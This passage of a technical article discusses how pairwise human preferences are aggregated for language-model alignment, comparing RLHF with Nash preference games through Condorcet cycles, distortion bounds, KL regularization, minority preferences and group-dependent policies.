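The chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 much faster. Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of no cycle falls at least exponentially in n. They also show that any cycle implies a cycle of three responses, so checking triples is enough. With three labelers and equal weights, a given triple forms a cycle with probability 1/18. Triples that share no response are independent, so the chance that a thousand responses contain no cycle is at most (17/18)^333, or about 5 in a billion.

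### Small panels and large populations

These theorems describe the majorities within a panel of m labelers, which can differ from those in the population that supplies the labelers. Liu and colleagues show that the Luce model is equivalent to giving each response an independent random score and ranking the scores. From the distribution of these scores, the share of the population that prefers response i to response j is

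P(y_i ≻ y_j) = λ_i / (λ_i + λ_j),

where λ_i is the weight of response i. This is the Bradley–Terry model with reward log λ_i, so the population has no cycles, and if one response has the largest weight, it is the Condorcet winner and both methods find it. The cycles and missing winners in the theorem come from asking too few people. (With equal weights, all responses tie in the population, and it has no Condorcet winner either.)

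The number of labelers needed to recover the winner grows slowly with the number of responses. Suppose the population's winner beats every rival by at least δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, a panel of m labelers fails to give it a majority over a particular rival with probability at most exp(−2mδ²). The winner therefore beats all n − 1 rivals in the panel with at least 95 percent probability if

m ≥ log[20(n − 1)] / (2δ²).

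With δ = 0.1, about 500 labelers are enough for a thousand responses, and about 10,000 are enough for e^200 responses. The required number of labelers rises quickly as the margin δ shrinks. If the weights of n responses are spread evenly over a fixed range, the top two differ by an amount proportional to 1/n, so δ shrinks as responses are added. Liu and colleagues keep m fixed while n grows and leave open what happens when both grow.

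Real responses also depart from the model because its weights are bounded, which limits how much better one response can be than another. If the largest weight is ten times the smallest, at most 91 percent of the population prefers any response to any other, whereas nearly everyone prefers a coherent answer to gibberish. When a few responses are far better than the rest, only those few are plausible winners, so the relevant n is small.

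The model's random scores are also independent across responses, so a labeler who likes one paraphrase is no more likely to like another. Real labelers' opinions of paraphrases are surely correlated. One answer might then beat all other answers even though, because of slight preferences among its wordings, no exact text beats every other text.

Shared structure in labelers' preferences can guarantee a Condorcet winner. Suppose that responses differ only in length, and that each labeler has an ideal length and likes a response less the further it is from that ideal. If the number of labelers is odd, one of them has the median ideal length. That labeler and everyone whose ideal is at least as long form a majority, and they all prefer the median labeler's favorite response to any shorter one. The same argument works for longer responses, so the median labeler's favorite is the Condorcet winner,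 however many responses there are.

Liu and colleagues show that the theorem still holds when some labelers have arbitrary rankings, as long as enough of the others follow the Luce model independently. With five labelers, for example, one can rank the responses in any way. But the result doesn't cover cases where most labelers share a preference about quality or topic that the model leaves out. The theorem therefore shows that winners are rare under one model of disagreement, and how often they occur on real prompts has to be measured.

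### Cycles in measured preferences

Liu and colleagues also simulated populations by randomly drawing the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses. About 6 percent of the draws had a majority cycle, and the rest, ties aside, had a Condorcet winner. For real data, they cite a 2001 study that found a majority cycle in a large electorate, but one example doesn't show how often cycles occur outside simulations.

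Most measurements for language models come from a single model acting as judge. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested GPT-4-Turbo in four scenarios, each comparing the outputs of three models, and found non-transitive judgments in all four scenarios. These judgments were generally more common when the three models performed more similarly. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, was less consistent. Changing the prompt seems to help little. According to *ELSPR* (2025), earlier researchers tried six prompt templates and got only limited improvements.

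*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports an intransitivity rate of 2 percent for GPT-4o's labels on Nectar, a dataset of model responses. GPT-4o was more consistent than Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker judge. It also tended to favor whichever response came first, so part of a judge's inconsistency may come from the order of the responses.

These figures matter for training because the judge's preferences often define the game. If a judge's comparisons of the best responses form a cycle, the game has no Condorcet winner, whatever people think of those responses. But the figures don't measure how often the majority preferences of people form a cycle. People with consistent individual preferences can still produce a majority cycle, as in the classic three-way example, and many individuals' inconsistencies can cancel out when averaged.

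Measuring human majorities directly takes many judgments. By the earlier calculation, identifying one 60–40 majority with 95 percent reliability takes about 65 labelers. Seven responses form 21 pairs, so a study would need nearly 1,400 judgments for each prompt.

### Strength of preference

A majority comparison counts a labeler who barely prefers a response as much as one who strongly prefers it. The two tables below show possible utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the five labelers in the running example. Both tables give the same rankings.

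| Case 1 | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labelers | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Two labelers | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

| Case 2 | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labelers | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two labelers | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.60 |

In the first case, the majority slightly prefers y3, while the minority strongly prefers a different response. In the second, y3 is much better on average. The preference game chooses y3 in both cases, and RLHF with uniform sampling chooses y1 in both.

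Supporters of Borda's rule can reply that it uses some indirect evidence of strength, but in the running example that evidence favors y1 or y3 depending on how often labelers see y2. Utilities don't change with the sampling distribution, so the fitted reward can't reliably measure them.

If rankings are the only evidence, putting all the probability on either y1 or y3 is risky. Suppose three labelers value y3 at 0.01 and the other responses at almost nothing, while the other two value y1 at 1 and y3 at 0. The average utility of y1 is then at least 66 times that of y3. Reversing the strengths makes y3 better by as large a factor, and the factor can be arbitrarily large in either direction. An even split between y1 and y3 is much safer. Everyone prefers y1 to y2, so either y1 or y3 must have the highest average utility, and the split achieves at least half of that utility whatever the strengths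 are.

### How much utility a method can lose

Distortion measures this risk. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines it as the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the trained policy's average utility, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means the trained policy achieves the highest possible average utility for every population. If labelers always choose the response they prefer, both Borda's rule and every Condorcet-consistent rule have infinite distortion, as in the example above.

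Gölz and colleagues get finite values by assuming that labelers sometimes choose the response they like less, and do so more often when the two utilities are close. A labeler with utilities u between 0 and 1 chooses y over y' with probability σ(s·[u(y) − u(y')]). Here s sets how reliably choices follow utilities. The paper writes it as β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty. P(y ≻ y') is the average of these probabilities over the population, so it now contains some information about how strong the preferences are.

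Let U(y) be the average utility of y, and let ℓ = [σ(s) − 1/2]/s. On utility differences from 0 to 1, the curve σ(s·d) − 1/2 lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope s/4, and above the straight line joining its endpoints, which has slope sℓ. Applying these two bounds to each labeler and averaging gives

P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 ≤ s·[U(y)/4 − ℓ·U(y')].

The same inequality holds for policies. The Nash solution π wins at least half the time against any policy, including the policy π' with the highest average utility. The left side is therefore at least zero when π takes the place of y and π' the place of y', so U(π')/U(π) is at most

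1/(4ℓ) = (s/2)·(1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s)).

For large s, this is about s/2. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee lower distortion when there are many responses and each labeler makes one comparison. For unregularized RLHF, they prove an upper bound equal to the square of this expression, and they prove that its true distortion is larger than the game's and grows at least as fast as s. The table gives values of these bounds.

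| s | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Game: worst-case distortion | RLHF: upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

A Condorcet winner can come close to the game's worst case. At s = 5, suppose 1 percent of labelers value response a at 1 and b at 0, while the other 99 percent value b at 0.004 and a at 0. The large group chooses almost at random, and b wins 50.002 percent of the comparisons. The game gives b all the probability, although a's average utility is 2.5 times as high. With only two responses, RLHF also chooses b.

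### The welfare guarantee with a KL penalty

Halpern and colleagues report that the game keeps its optimal guarantee for any reference model and any KL strength. Gölz and colleagues' theorems support this. As shown earlier, the regularized equilibrium loses at most half the time to any policy that is at least as close to π_ref. Applying the inequality for average utilities to such a policy gives the same bound as before, at every τ.

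The guarantee only compares the equilibrium with policies that are no further from the reference model π_ref than the equilibrium is. With a strong penalty, all of those policies are close to π_ref, and they may all have low average utility if π_ref rarely produces good responses. The guarantee therefore does not limit the loss caused by the penalty itself.

RLHF has no comparable guarantee. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in s with a KL constraint, and that it can be unlimited even at a fixed s if the two responses in a comparison aren't drawn independently. The following numbers illustrate their construction for the exponential case at s = 10.

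| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 99.98% of labelers | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 0.02% of labelers | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |
| Share of wins against c | 0.0223% | 0.0245% | 50% |

Both a and b lose almost every comparison with c, but b loses slightly less often because a few labelers strongly prefer it. If labelers almost always compare a and b with c rather than with each other, b gets a higher fitted reward than a. Suppose the reference model π_ref produces a and b equally often and almost never produces c. A policy that must stay near π_ref can then only choose between a and b. RLHF chooses b, which has about one five-hundredth of a's average utility. The game chooses a, because 73 percent of direct comparisons favor it.

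This case requires an extreme mismatch between the comparison data and the reference model. The fit ranks b above a only if each makes up less than about one in 20,000 of the sampled responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the compared responses come from the reference model itself, which is closer to common practice. Their results also describe worst cases, so they don't show that RLHF usually produces lower average utility than the game.

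More informative data could reduce the loss for either method. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under suitable assumptions, collecting two comparisons from each annotator instead of one identifies the mix of preferences in the population. A developer could then optimize average utility or another goal, such as one that gives more weight to the worst-off. How long an annotator takes to choose can also indicate how strong a preference is.

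### Minority views

In the running example, giving y3 all the probability means that two of the five labelers never see their favorite response. In 2024, Jiancong Xiao and coauthors called a related problem "preference collapse". As Liu and colleagues describe it, RLHF can give the highest-reward response more probability than people's preferences would suggest, even when the reward model captures those preferences correctly. If 60 percent of labelers prefer one of two responses, both RLHF with a negligible penalty and the preference game produce that response every time.

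Regularization can prevent this. With a uniform reference model and τ = 1, the RLHF policy is proportional to exp(r(y)), so

π(y) / [π(y) + π(y')] = σ(r(y) − r(y')).

When the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the right side equals P(y ≻ y'), and the policy produces the two responses in the same ratio as labelers choose them. If labelers split 60–40, so does the policy. With any other reference model, the policy also depends on that model's probabilities, so the two ratios no longer match.

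Whether a policy should match people's preferences in this way depends on the prompt. Liu and colleagues focus mainly on prompts that ask for opinions. On a factual question where 5 percent of labelers prefer a wrong answer, a matching policy would give that answer 5 percent of the time, so putting all the mass on the winner is clearly better. But a training objective applies the same τ to opinion and factual prompts.

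*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* by Kim and colleagues proposes another option, a population-proportional policy, in which each response's probability depends on how many people favor it. In the running example, exact proportionality would give y3 a probability of 60 percent and y1 a probability of 40 percent. Pairwise shares don't always determine these proportions. If half the population ranks a ≻ b ≻ c and half ranks c ≻ b ≻ a, every pair ties and b is nobody's favorite. If half ranks b ≻ a ≻ c and half ranks c ≻ a ≻ b, every pair also ties, but b is the favorite of half.

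### When the game randomizes

When there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, the solution to the unregularized game is a mix of several responses. Liu and colleagues see this as an advantage because it preserves minority preferences without a penalty. The mix preserves some diversity, but its probabilities need not be proportional to the number of people who favor each response. This mismatch can occur, for example, when the rankings of three groups form a cycle.

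| Ranking | Share of labelers | Probability of the group's favorite in the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| y1 ≻ y2 ≻ y3 | 48% | 56% |
| y2 ≻ y3 ≻ y1 | 30% | 4% |
| y3 ≻ y1 ≻ y2 | 22% | 40% |

The smallest group's favorite appears ten times as often as the middle group's. By the earlier rule for three-way cycles, y2 gets little mass because y3 beats y1 by only 52 to 48. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an equilibrium can fail to reflect some preferences at all and call for methods that avoid this.

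Others see the randomness as a defect, since two people who ask the same question can get different answers for no reason connected with either of them. In Stackelberg learning from human feedback, proposed in 2025, a leader commits to a response and a follower sees it before replying. Without a penalty, the leader's response y wins with probability min over y' of P(y ≻ y'), because the follower can pick the best reply to it. The leader gains nothing by randomizing, since the follower sees whichever response is drawn.

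If a Condorcet winner exists, the leader chooses it, because its lowest win rate is 1/2, against itself, while every other response wins less than half the time against the winner. If there is none, the leader picks the response whose worst defeat is narrowest. In the example above, the lowest win rates are 48 percent for y1, 30 percent for y2 and 22 percent for y3, so the leader always produces y1. The leader's answer is predictable, but a majority prefers y3 to it, and the other two groups never get their favorite.

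### Different policies for different people

These proposals all give everyone who sends the same prompt an answer from the same distribution. If a system knew which of the five labelers was asking, it could give y3 to three of them and y1 to the other two, and each would get their first choice. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) studies a version of this idea for groups that may overlap. Its algorithm learns a policy that depends on a user's group memberships. Up to sampling error, no single allowed distribution of responses beats this policy on average within any group. The distortion bound for the preference game then holds for each group separately, whereas the ordinary game guarantees it only for the population as a whole.

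Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The ratings served as utilities, and each person in the training data contributed one simulated comparison. The six groups, defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise, included the whole population. For each group, they calculated distortion by dividing the utility of the best single allowed distribution by the utility of the trained policy. In a second test, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The table shows the average distortion of the worst-off group.

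| Policy | Coffee ratings | Answer ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on group | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Preference game, one policy for all | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Uniform reference | 1.12 | 1.74 |

With the coffee data, the game raised average utility for the whole population but lowered it for several groups, so its worst-off group did worse than under random choice. This happened even though the KL constraint limited every policy to giving any one coffee at most about 73 percent of the probability. The uniform policy did badly in the second test partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

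In these tests the simulated labelers always chose the response they rated higher, a case in which the distortion theorems give no finite guarantee. The policy that depends on groups also had the advantage when choices were noisier. At s = 4, its worst-group figure for coffee was 1.09, compared with 1.27 for the game. The researchers deliberately included groups whose tastes differed from the average, so the size of the gap may not be typical. Neither test included RLHF, so the results bear on how much is lost by giving everyone the same policy, not on whether RLHF or the game loses less.
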